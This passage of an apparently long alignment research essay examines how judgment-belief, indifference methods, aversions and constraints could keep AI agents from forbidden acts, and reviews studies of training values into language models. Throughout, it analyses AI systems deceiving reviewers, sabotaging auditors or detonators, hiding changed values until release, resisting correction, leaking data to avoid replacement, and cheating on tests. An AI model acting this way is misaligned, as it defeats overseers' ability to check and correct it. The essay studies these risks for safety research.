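Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a general way to build such an agent. They aim for simple changes to an agent's rewards that designers could make without fully understanding those rewards. One kind of change lets a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to cause the event. Another lets designers later replace one reward with another, by compensating the agent so that it has no reason to resist or prepare for the change. The third produces *effective disbelief*, in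 which the agent acts as if some event could not happen but still predicts it accurately.

In their example, someone certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who thinks heads quite possible will do the same if their reward is fixed at the same amount whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet then costs them nothing.

The proof is short. Let Z be the event the agent should disregard, and let c be the fixed reward it gets if Z happens. An act's expected reward is

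P(Z) × c + P(not-Z) × (the act's expected reward if Z does not happen).

If the agent can't affect Z, then P(Z), P(not-Z) and c are the same for every act. Only the last factor differs, so the agent picks the act that is best if Z does not happen. For J, the event to disregard (Z) is the absence of judgment.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is close to the imaginary auditor. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to customers it thinks are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are old enough, and judging by looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot can check a customer's ID, but loses a point for doing so. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will, correcting any mistake and taking a point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone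 without. A robot that maximises its points gives everybody a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.5 if it judged by looks.

The remedy is to count the robot's points only when a human checks. For a customer who looks too young, giving a wristband is now worth −1/3 of a point on average and refusing is worth 0, so the robot refuses, even though it knows that a human will check only one customer in a hundred. It needs no false belief about the checks, and learning more about how rare they are will not change what it does.

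*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a related design in which the agent learns with one world model and plans with a second, edited one. The edits can leave the agent indifferent to things the first model represents. Designers could make J true in the planning model. Prediction errors would keep correcting the first model, but designers would not score the second on its predictions. They would still have to keep the agent useful. Deleting everything the agent values would always make it indifferent, but then nothing would connect its behaviour to its task.

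A conditional agent also avoids most of the pressures on an unfalsifiable belief. A long doctrine or a suspicious origin in training can lower p, but the agent still complies as long as p is above zero. It can also ignore judges who punish mercy, provided J includes the claim that no such judge exists. The designers have already decided between rival judges by choosing which worlds the agent cares about.

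At a credence of exactly zero, the rule gives no answer, because it depends on what would follow from something the agent considers impossible. In *Utility indifference*, an earlier paper on a similar technique, Armstrong (2010) warns that such a calculation divides zero by zero. He suggests tying the technique to something like the outcome of a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant whatever the AI learns. For J, this suggests a cheap version of the real auditor. A company could use a quantum device to select one agent in a million for a complete review, and build its agents to care only about cases where the device selects them. The belief in a possible review would be true, and its probability would never fall. But each agent would still have every reason to deceive the reviewers in the cases it cares about.

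### The price of ignoring the other worlds

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that there is no judgment, and someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if there is and costs 1,000 if there isn't. By its own credences, the bet loses about 999 on average. The conditional agent accepts anyway, because it counts the gain and ignores the loss. Unlike an agent that designers have made certain of J, it knows it will almost surely lose.

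Such a bet can arise without a bookmaker. For example, the agent might manage security for a warehouse. If an automatic auditor catches every thief, the guards are a waste of money, and dismissing them saves 1. If there is no auditor, dismissing them leads to thefts that cost 1,000. The conditional agent dismisses the guards even though it can accurately explain why this will probably end badly.

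The conditional agent would also see no use in finding out whether the auditor exists. An ordinary agent that thought the auditor as likely to exist as not would keep the guards, but a perfect test would be worth 0.5 to it, since half the time the result would let it dismiss them and save 1. The test is worth nothing to the conditional agent, because the auditor exists in all the worlds it cares about and it would dismiss the guards anyway. It would still want to know what the auditor penalises, because that matters if J is true. But a lack of interest in evidence is an awkward trait in an AI that people hope to correct. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives not valuing learning as one reason an AI that is uncertain about human preferences might not defer to people who want to switch it off.

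These problems depend on which J the designers chose. If the judge acts only after the agent's last observation, an unguarded warehouse loses the same goods whether or not the judge exists. The agent would plan for everything before the end in nearly the same way as if it ignored J, except that it would avoid forbidden acts. Nobody could settle a bet on such a judge either. Some odd effects could remain, because the agent also acts on whatever else would probably be true if J were true. An agent that cared only about worlds in which simulators judge it would plan as though it were certainly in a simulation, and if it thought most simulations were short, it would neglect the distant future.

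Another problem arises if the agent can influence whether J is true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof requires an "unriggable" event, meaning one whose probability the agent's choices can't change. The agent can't change whether a cosmic judge exists, but it can change whether there is an auditor in the company's basement. Suppose the designers give every world without an auditor a fixed value of 50, and the agent expects to achieve only 20 in a world with one. The agent then has a reason to dismantle the auditor. If the fixed value were 0, it would have a reason to build more auditors.

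Leaving out the fixed value and just telling the agent to assume J leads to stranger behavior. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and rig a switch that turns the auditor off unless the ticket wins. Because the agent assumes the auditor is running, it would conclude that the ticket had won and act as though the switch had made it rich.

The extra weight of 50 has the same weakness. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities normally doesn't change its choices, but if the agent can affect J, the zero point matters. Multiplying by 50 turns a utility of 20 in a world with an auditor into 1,000, and a utility of −20 into −1,000, so the agent may end up strongly wanting an auditor or strongly wanting to avoid one. *Utility vs Probability* considers choosing the constant so that the agent expects to do equally well with or without J. But that requires the agent's own probability estimates,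 and the balance has to hold again after every earlier event that could upset it.

### An aversion with no judge in it

Designers could also leave the judge out and make the agent averse to the acts a judge would have condemned. With an aversion of 100, the forbidden act is worth 1 − 100 = −99 whether or not J is true, so the agent complies at any credence in J, including zero. It can evaluate the bet, the guards and the test for an auditor like any other agent with accurate beliefs, because its values no longer involve J.

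| Agent | Forbidden act at p = 0.001 | Forbidden act at p = 0.0001 | The losing bet at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that fears judgment | Commits it | Commits it | Refuses |
| Weight of 50 on worlds with judgment | Refrains | Commits it | Refuses |
| Counts only worlds with judgment | Refrains | Refrains | Accepts |
| Aversion of 100 to the act itself | Refrains | Refrains | Refuses |

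The averse agent does best on all three, but its designers have to say what it should be averse to. Armstrong saw this problem in 2010. He imagined people keeping a finger on a detonator in case an AI turned against them, and asked how to stop the AI from interfering with the explosives. Anyone who knew exactly how much the AI valued defecting could adjust its utilities directly, but they could also set that value to zero or minus infinity and not need the explosives. He designed his method for cases in which people understand neither the AI's utilities nor what would count as defection.

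A list of condemned acts will have gaps. An agent averse to deleting backups might overwrite them with blank files, and one averse to false statements might mislead people with true ones. J also has to specify what the judge punishes, or it gives no guidance. The conditional agent needs the same information to know which acts lead to a loss if J is true. A judge adds only a way to refer to standards that nobody has written out in full. The designers can describe a judge who condemns wrongdoing and leave the agent to work out the details.

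An aversion can have that advantage without requiring the agent to believe that a judge exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke do something similar when they let a reward depend on an event without encouraging the agent to bring it about. In another version of the concert example, the robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID, so handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase its reward at the bar. The robot never has to actually check everyone, which would lose it a point per customer. Designers could likewise make an agent averse to whatever a careful reviewer would condemn after seeing all the facts, even if no reviewer will ever look.

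This agent still relies on a belief about what the reviewer would say. If it gives probability q to the reviewer condemning an act, its expected aversion is 100q, and it refrains from an act worth 1 only if q is above 0.01. Like a believer in J, it could justify an act to itself by deciding that the reviewer would almost certainly forgive it. But better prediction affects this belief differently from a false J, because a more capable agent should predict a careful reviewer's judgment more accurately, and q should rise towards 1 where the reviewer really would condemn the act. The remaining danger is that the designers chose the wrong reviewer, for example one who condemns only what looks bad to the people who graded the agent's training.

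The size of the aversion also matters. An act worth 150 would tempt the averse agent, just as it would tempt an agent certain that judgment will bring a penalty of 100. When the agent's reasons no longer involve a judge, its choice no longer depends on p, but the designers must still decide how large a gain it should be able to resist.

### Whether the belief is still there

One could object that the aversion is just belief in J under another name, and for the forbidden act by itself this is partly right. An agent that only fears judgment would gain 1 from the act in worlds without a judge, so its values favour the act there, while the averse agent's values oppose it. A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* shows that if a change in values reverses the agent's preference in some possible world, no change in credence can copy it unless the agent rules that world out entirely. The aversion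 therefore produces the behaviour that only complete certainty in J could have produced. An observer who saw only the agent's refusal could describe it as aversion or as certainty in J.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether choices can settle such questions. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues against a common view that the problem is solvable only if the person can influence which state comes about. That view would make J a particularly hard case, because the agent can't influence a cosmic judge. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed asking people about imaginary acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world, so that their uncertainty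 about the state no longer matters.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that some pairs of belief and value that determine the same preferences are not psychologically equivalent, so one pair may describe the agent's mind more accurately than another. This seems right for AI agents, because researchers can examine the forecasts of an agent's world model as well as its choices. If the agent predicts that misdeeds will go unpunished and its forecasts are well calibrated, it does not believe in a visible judge, whatever weights its designers have put into its utilities.

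Neither the extra weight nor the conditional rule leaves a false belief in the world model, but both keep J as part of what the agent cares about. To evaluate an act, such an agent must still imagine a world with a judge and work out what the judge would do there. An agent averse to the act itself doesn't need to do this. Researchers could check the difference by convincing each agent that the judge had decided to permit the forbidden act, or that the sanction was now trivial. The weighted and conditional agents would then commit the act. The averse agent would not, so it is fair to say that its aversion has replaced the belief.

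The version with an imaginary reviewer falls in between. The agent should change its conduct if it learns more about what the reviewer would condemn, but not if it learns whether anyone is actually reviewing it.

### Aversions and constraints

A belief in judgment and an aversion to an act can both stop an agent from acting, but they leave it wanting different things. In Armstrong's detonator example, an AI that fears the explosives still wants whatever it would gain by defecting, so it has a reason to seize the detonator or the person holding it. For a very intelligent AI, this would be only a slight extra difficulty. An agent that expects judgment likewise has a reason to hide from the judge, or to look for an act the judge has failed to forbid. An agent that is averse to the act itself has no reason to hide from a judge, because its aversion doesn't depend on one.

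Armstrong's own solution was to make the AI indifferent to the explosion. Suppose it expects a value of 80 if the explosives don't go off and 0 if they do. Adding 80 to the value of every world in which they go off makes the two expected values equal, so the AI gains nothing by tampering with the explosives. It may still defect, but it will probably do so without first taking control of them, since that would only complicate its plan. Using this method with a real auditor would protect the auditor from sabotage but would also remove the deterrent, because the agent would no longer mind being caught.

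A *constraint* removes an option from those the agent may choose, whatever the agent wants. An aversion is one of the agent's wants, which it weighs against the others. Suppose an agent has an aversion of 100 to the deletion of any set of safety records, whoever deletes it. If the agent could stop another agent from deleting five sets by deleting one itself, it would, because a loss of 100 is better than a loss of 500. A constraint against deleting records would forbid this. Narrowing the aversion to the agent's own deletions doesn't make it a constraint, since the agent would still delete one set today to avoid deleting five next week. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same distinction between treating violations of rights as a bad thing to minimise and treating rights as "side constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.

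Which of these resembles J depends on what the judge punishes. If the judge punishes an agent only for what it does itself, a believer will refuse to delete one set of records to save five, unless it cares about the records for other reasons. It will still delete one set today if the alternative is five punishments next week. A judge who punished agents for failing to prevent harm would produce something more like the broad aversion. The phrase "acts a judge would condemn" doesn't specify what the judge punishes, so designers who translate J into values have to decide that themselves.

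Constraints also have problems. If a constraint only blocks the delete command, the agent still wants the records gone and may overwrite them instead. An aversion to losing the records would cover both methods. Constraints also handle small risks poorly, and nearly every act has some chance of leading to harm. An agent with an aversion multiplies the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 100 hardly matters. A constraint needs a cut-off. If it forbids any act that might delete records, the agent can't even turn on a computer without risking a violation. If it allows chances below 1%, the agent can take that risk repeatedly, and after a hundred acts that each have a chance just under 1%, the probability that at least one set of records is gone is about 63%.

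## Whether values wear away too

An aversion to forbidden acts is useful only while the agent keeps it. Designers who move J's content into an agent's values no longer have to worry that evidence will refute it, but a more capable agent might lose those values in some other way. According to a well-known argument, it would instead protect them.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their own goals unless their designers deliberately counteracted this tendency. A later summary, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist an attempt to make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

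The summary allows for exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might prefer partly changed goals to destruction. In each case, refusing any change would serve the system's present goals worse than accepting one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Suppose an agent will have ten chances to delete a set of safety records. It would gain 1 from each deletion, but it also has an aversion that subtracts 100 each time. The agent can remove this aversion from its own code.

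| Agent | How it judges the future | Keeping the aversion | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing that its conduct would change | 0 | −990 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its conduct would not change | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 0 | +10 |

The realistic agent foresees that without the aversion it would delete all ten sets. It scores that outcome at 10 × (1 − 100) by its present values, so it keeps the aversion. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping the aversion and removing it, and might remove it by accident. The hedonistic agent removes it, and would do even better by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

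Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every version it later turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do, and that neither its utility function nor its predictions about the world depend on the changes it has made. It covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and doesn't rule out tampering with what the agent observes. For example, a chess agent whose goal is to receive reports of victory might alter the program that sends them. Language models don't explicitly maximise a utility function, so the theorem applies to them only as far as they behave like realistic agents.

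The theorem protects the aversion, because an averse agent's present values give it a reason to leave its aversion alone, but it does not protect the belief. An agent that gives J a credence of 0.5 will refrain from an act that would gain it 10 if judgment would lose it 1,000. But a free and reliable test of J would be worth 5 to the agent, because half the time the test would show that it could safely commit the act. Its present values therefore give it a reason to investigate the judge.

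This durability also makes mistakes harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they want to correct an error in its utility function. An agent designed to refine its values as it learns may even turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent would try to keep a badly chosen aversion, though it might drop a badly chosen J in the face of evidence.

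### When the judge drops out of the world model

Even an agent that wants to keep its values may become unable to apply them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal would then no longer tell it which states are desirable. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its account of what the world contains.

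He proposes translating the goal. The agent matches states of its new model to states of its old one in the way that best preserves what it would observe and the effects of its actions. It then gives each new state the utility of the old state it matches, or an average if it matches several.

His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it thinks has four positions, and then discovers that there are five. The mapping matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The new middle position matches the old second and third about equally. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same mapping would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five and about 0.5 to the third. The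 agent would then stand in the fourth, although nothing in its original goal determines whether that is correct.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It still suggests what might happen to a value that refers to a judge. Suppose an agent's model includes a judge who condemns every deletion of records, and the agent then adopts a better model without a judge. The new state "records deleted" would probably match the old state "records deleted and condemned", because the old model has no other state in which the records are gone. The utility of −100 would carry over, and the agent would keep avoiding deletions even though nobody condemns them.

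By contrast, if an agent was always unsure about the judge, its old model already includes a world in which the records are gone and no judge exists, and the agent is indifferent to that outcome. If it becomes convinced that there is no judge, it has nothing to translate and stops caring about deletions. Habdank wants the AI to hold his doctrine as a hypothesis, so a wish to please his optimizer would disappear in this way.

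An agent can be averse to harming people without believing in a judge, but it might have to translate "harm" and "people" too. If it came to describe minds as patterns of computation, it would have to decide whether deleting a copy of someone counts as killing them. De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining goals over the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and such an agent might manipulate its observations instead.

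### Values that depend on facts

Some things that look like values are conclusions drawn from a value and a belief. An agent might protect safety records only because it believes that people use them to prevent accidents. If it learns that nobody has opened them for years, it loses its reason to protect them, though it cares about accidents as much as before. Losing that reason is desirable when the belief was false. But if designers taught the agent that it should avoid an act because a judge condemns it, the agent's aversion could depend on J and disappear with it.

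The same problem could arise with more ordinary explanations. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a document describing how a model should behave. One gave only five rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one instead added many more detailed rules. The researchers trained models on documents discussing each version, then on examples of good conduct, and tested them as agents tempted to misbehave. Models that had learned only the five rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the five rules alone, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

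Explanations evidently help a model apply its rules honestly, but some of them are factual claims that could stop being true. In a related document, Li and colleagues warned models against reasoning that the ends justify the means, partly because a model's knowledge is limited. A much more capable AI with a long record of better judgment than its overseers would have evidence that this reason no longer applied to it. Designers who want an aversion to last should therefore check which of the claims supporting it would still be true of such an AI.

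### Learning where a value came from

An agent might also reconsider a value after learning where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that human values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without regard to moral truth. They compare this to learning that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, which would leave you with no reason to believe it. An AI could make a similar argument about its own values, because its training rewarded what its developers wanted, whether or not that was right.

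Dale and Saad think it would be hard to keep such arguments from a capable AI. The premises are scattered throughout any large body of text, and the reasoning has other uses. If an AI noticed that someone had removed the premises, it might infer that they would have justified changing its values.

Training the AI to respond properly to these arguments is also difficult. If it ignored all of them in training, it might take them seriously later. If it accepted all of them, its values could change quickly. If it learned to accept only some, it might accept the wrong ones. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to discard a bias in favour of humans because the bias comes from tribal instincts, and then, for the same reason, stops giving special importance to friends and family. An AI whose values had changed would have a reason to hide this until after its release, as a child in a strict religious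 home may hide her doubts until she leaves.

One reply is that a terminal value needs no evidence. The pill undermines the belief about baobabs because beliefs are supposed to match the facts. An aversion to deleting records isn't an estimate of anything, so learning that designers installed it doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake. A realistic agent would judge any proposed change by its current values, including the aversion, and would reject the change.

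This reply works for an agent that simply wants the records to survive, but not for one that wants to do whatever is truly good and avoids deleting records because it believes deletion is bad. That belief may have no better support than the belief about baobabs. Dale and Saad are mostly concerned with values of this second kind, since they discuss whether values have good "epistemic credentials".

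People sometimes reject even simple wants because of their origin. Someone who learns that an advertisement gave them a craving may try to get rid of it, apparently because they also want their desires to be their own. A language model trained on human writing could pick up that second want. Its aversion would then conflict with another of its values, even though nothing had shown the aversion to be false.

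The argument is harder to apply to values than to J. An agent can drop J because of where it came from and keep its other beliefs, most of which came from training that responded to facts. But all its values came from training. If that discredits one of them, it discredits the rest, including whichever value the agent would use to choose a replacement. Dale and Saad describe arguments against every value as arguably the least plausible kind. An argument against one value is more dangerous. An AI might decide that its concern for people came from human culture, while its aversion to deleting records came from a company protecting itself against lawsuits, and keep only the concern for people.

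### Aversions that obstruct other goals

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a trained restraint would last, for much the same reason they doubt a belief in a flat Earth would. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI able to achieve its objectives in many unfamiliar settings must be generally good at spotting obstacles and getting past them. An AI that saves merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network could use the same skills to get around overseers who slow it down. Developers could train it to avoid anything its overseers would disapprove of. But such acts would often still work, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to take advantage of this eventually, whatever "flinches" it learned early on.

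This assumes that the aversion isn't one of the AI's goals. If the AI wants not to deceive its overseers, deceiving them isn't an effective way to get what it wants, and its skill at spotting problems would help it avoid deceiving them by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a capable AI will defend its goals, because it would be worse at achieving them if it let people change them. By that argument, it would defend the aversion too if that were one of its goals.

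The disagreement is therefore about whether training produces a goal or a flinch, meaning a learned reaction to certain plans. A flinch could miss some of those plans. Suppose each harmful plan an agent considers has an independent 1% chance of getting past it. An agent that considers ten harmful plans then has about a 10% chance of finding one that gets past, and an agent that considers a thousand is almost certain to find one. So if a more capable agent considers more plans, the flinch could fail even though it hasn't weakened.

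A constraint can have the same weakness. As defined earlier, it removes an option regardless of what the agent wants, so it isn't part of the utility function that a realistic agent protects. In the example with ten sets of records, an agent with a constraint but no aversion would gain 10 by removing the constraint, and would do so unless the constraint also forbade that.

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function. An agent that began with a mixture of desires and aversions would have to decide which of them to include. If it treated an aversion as an obstacle to its real goals, it would leave it out of the utility function and then protect that function. Goal preservation doesn't settle this choice, because it applies only once the agent has a definite set of goals.

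Even an aversion that is a real goal may stop restraining the agent, because a more capable agent will find more valuable things to do. Designers would have to make the aversion strong enough to outweigh opportunities that the agent doesn't have yet.

### Training values into language models

All of these threats work through something the agent learns, reasons out or plans. Further training can change a value more directly, by adjusting the weights that produce it. The agent's preferences can't prevent the adjustment, and the new behaviour needs no supporting evidence. Experiments on language models mostly concern such changes.

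Some evidence suggests that trained preferences influence actions more readily than implanted beliefs do. The political training in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, mentioned earlier, affected what models did in a separate task. The same study used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed the attitudes they expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in other tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because the two kinds of training differed in subject as well as form.

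How a model learns something may matter more than whether it is a belief or a preference. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to respond as people with particular beliefs about themselves would when talking to a counsellor. Those trained to believe they were incapable then answered "I don't know" more often in unrelated tasks, by 7 to 16 percentage points in most of the models, and not because they knew less. The beliefs also remained when the models acted as an ordinary assistant, though the shift was only 44% to 88% as large. So a belief can also change conduct if a model learns it by reacting as a believer would. Training of this kind might install J more firmly.

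Li and colleagues used documents to influence which value a model learns from examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same taste to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

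They then tried a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on both the documents and examples of good conduct cut the rate of bad behavior from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this on their own, except that a very large number of examples with written reasoning eventually worked about as well for Qwen3-32B.

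In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted this method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents in which Gemini had them, and then trained it on conversations that displayed them. Each conversation was a single exchange about a difficult decision. The four tests were very different from these conversations. They involved a simulated therapy client with delusions, tasks that rewarded breaking rules, the email scenario, and a second model that spent five turns trying to provoke a lapse. Training on the conversations improved the results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved most of them.

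The early versions of Gemini trained on the documents could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Some conversation data, by contrast, taught a trait too broadly. After training on many examples in which asking for clarification was sensible, one model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" An aversion could spread in the same way, and an agent trained on many cases of refusing to delete safety records might refuse to delete anything.

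How designers describe a value may also affect how far it spreads. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends documents that describe who the model is. It suggests that "I am risk-averse" tells a model about its character, while a rule applies only to one kind of situation. If that is right, installing the value partly means installing a belief the model has about itself, and later training could give it evidence that it is a different kind of model.

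### What later training does to trained values

Results on whether these values survive further training conflict. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about its constitution for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved the model's conduct, and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found a much weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that acted well. They trained a second copy on the same number about AIs that acted badly, and gave a third none. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, without safety training.

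The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In most conversation tests, the first two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. The two studies used different documents and different later training, so it is hard to say why Anthropic's effect lasted.

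The subject of the later training may be part of the explanation. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights lost much of its trained compassion for animals after training on helpfulness but kept it after training on code. If this holds for more than this one model, a value can survive a lot of training that doesn't compete with it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of direct competition. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work fairly and ignores cost, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model chose the charter's crew 90%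 of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that clearly favoured the cheapest crew. For a profit-seeking model, replacing the same share with examples that clearly favoured the charter's crew reduced its choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

These numbers are less surprising if we count only the examples that distinguish the two motives. All 164 of those favored the same motive. The other 8,028 were equally consistent with fairness and profit, so they gave no evidence about which one the clerk should care about. A company that trains an agent on millions of tasks could easily include a few hundred that reward a forbidden shortcut, and most of the remaining tasks might give the agent no reason to use its aversion.

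In conversation, the changed model, which had mostly stopped following the charter, discussed and endorsed it about as often as the original model, which still followed it. But as the price of the charter's crew rose, the original model kept choosing that crew, while the changed model chose it less and less. The changed model's aversion seems more likely to have shrunk than vanished, which suggests that designers should measure a value by offering the agent larger and larger gains for acting against it.

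Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, using another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They rewarded it only on voyages where both motives gave the same answer, so the rewards never opposed the charter. The charter documents raised the model's rate of following the charter by 34% when it learned from examples, but by only 8% when it learned from rewards without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect at first, which then fell slightly. The model often discussed the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers don't know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

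An aversion also has to cover acts the designers never thought to include in training. When Baines and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air examples of five of the charter's seven rules, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Most of these results come from a single training run in an invented world, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones the researchers used.

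*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning that rewards conduct a model's character forbids, such as answering harmful requests or cheating on programming tests. Models trained to have a good character still learned to misbehave, even when the rewards also favoured following their written principles. They also made more excuses than gpt-oss-20b when answering harmful requests. In one case, a model treated such a request as a mathematics problem. A trained value evidently allows the same kind of excuse described earlier, in which a believer in J can keep its belief but decide that the judge would make an exception.

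More training in good conduct might delay violations less than designers hope. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that learns a disposition by counting observations, as a Bayesian learner would. If it learned from n observations of good conduct, about n contrary ones will reverse the disposition. But each contrary observation slightly raises the chance of a lapse, and these chances add up, so the median time to the first violation is only about √(2n log 2) steps. For n = 10,000, that is about 118 steps. A hundred times as much training would make that time only ten times as long, about 1,177 steps. The paper proposes testing this on a language model by varying the order and length of the two kinds of training.

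As described earlier, Jose and Stastny found that an implanted belief did not control what a model learned from later training, so values have no clear advantage over beliefs during that training. They may have one after training ends, when the weights are fixed but the agent keeps reading logs that bear on J and not on an aversion. To compare the two directly, researchers could install J in one copy of a model and an aversion to the same acts in another, and match the copies so that it takes the same gain to tempt each into those acts. They could then let both copies read records of unpunished violations, train both on the same few examples of rewarded violations, and measure after each step how large a gain it takes to tempt each copy.
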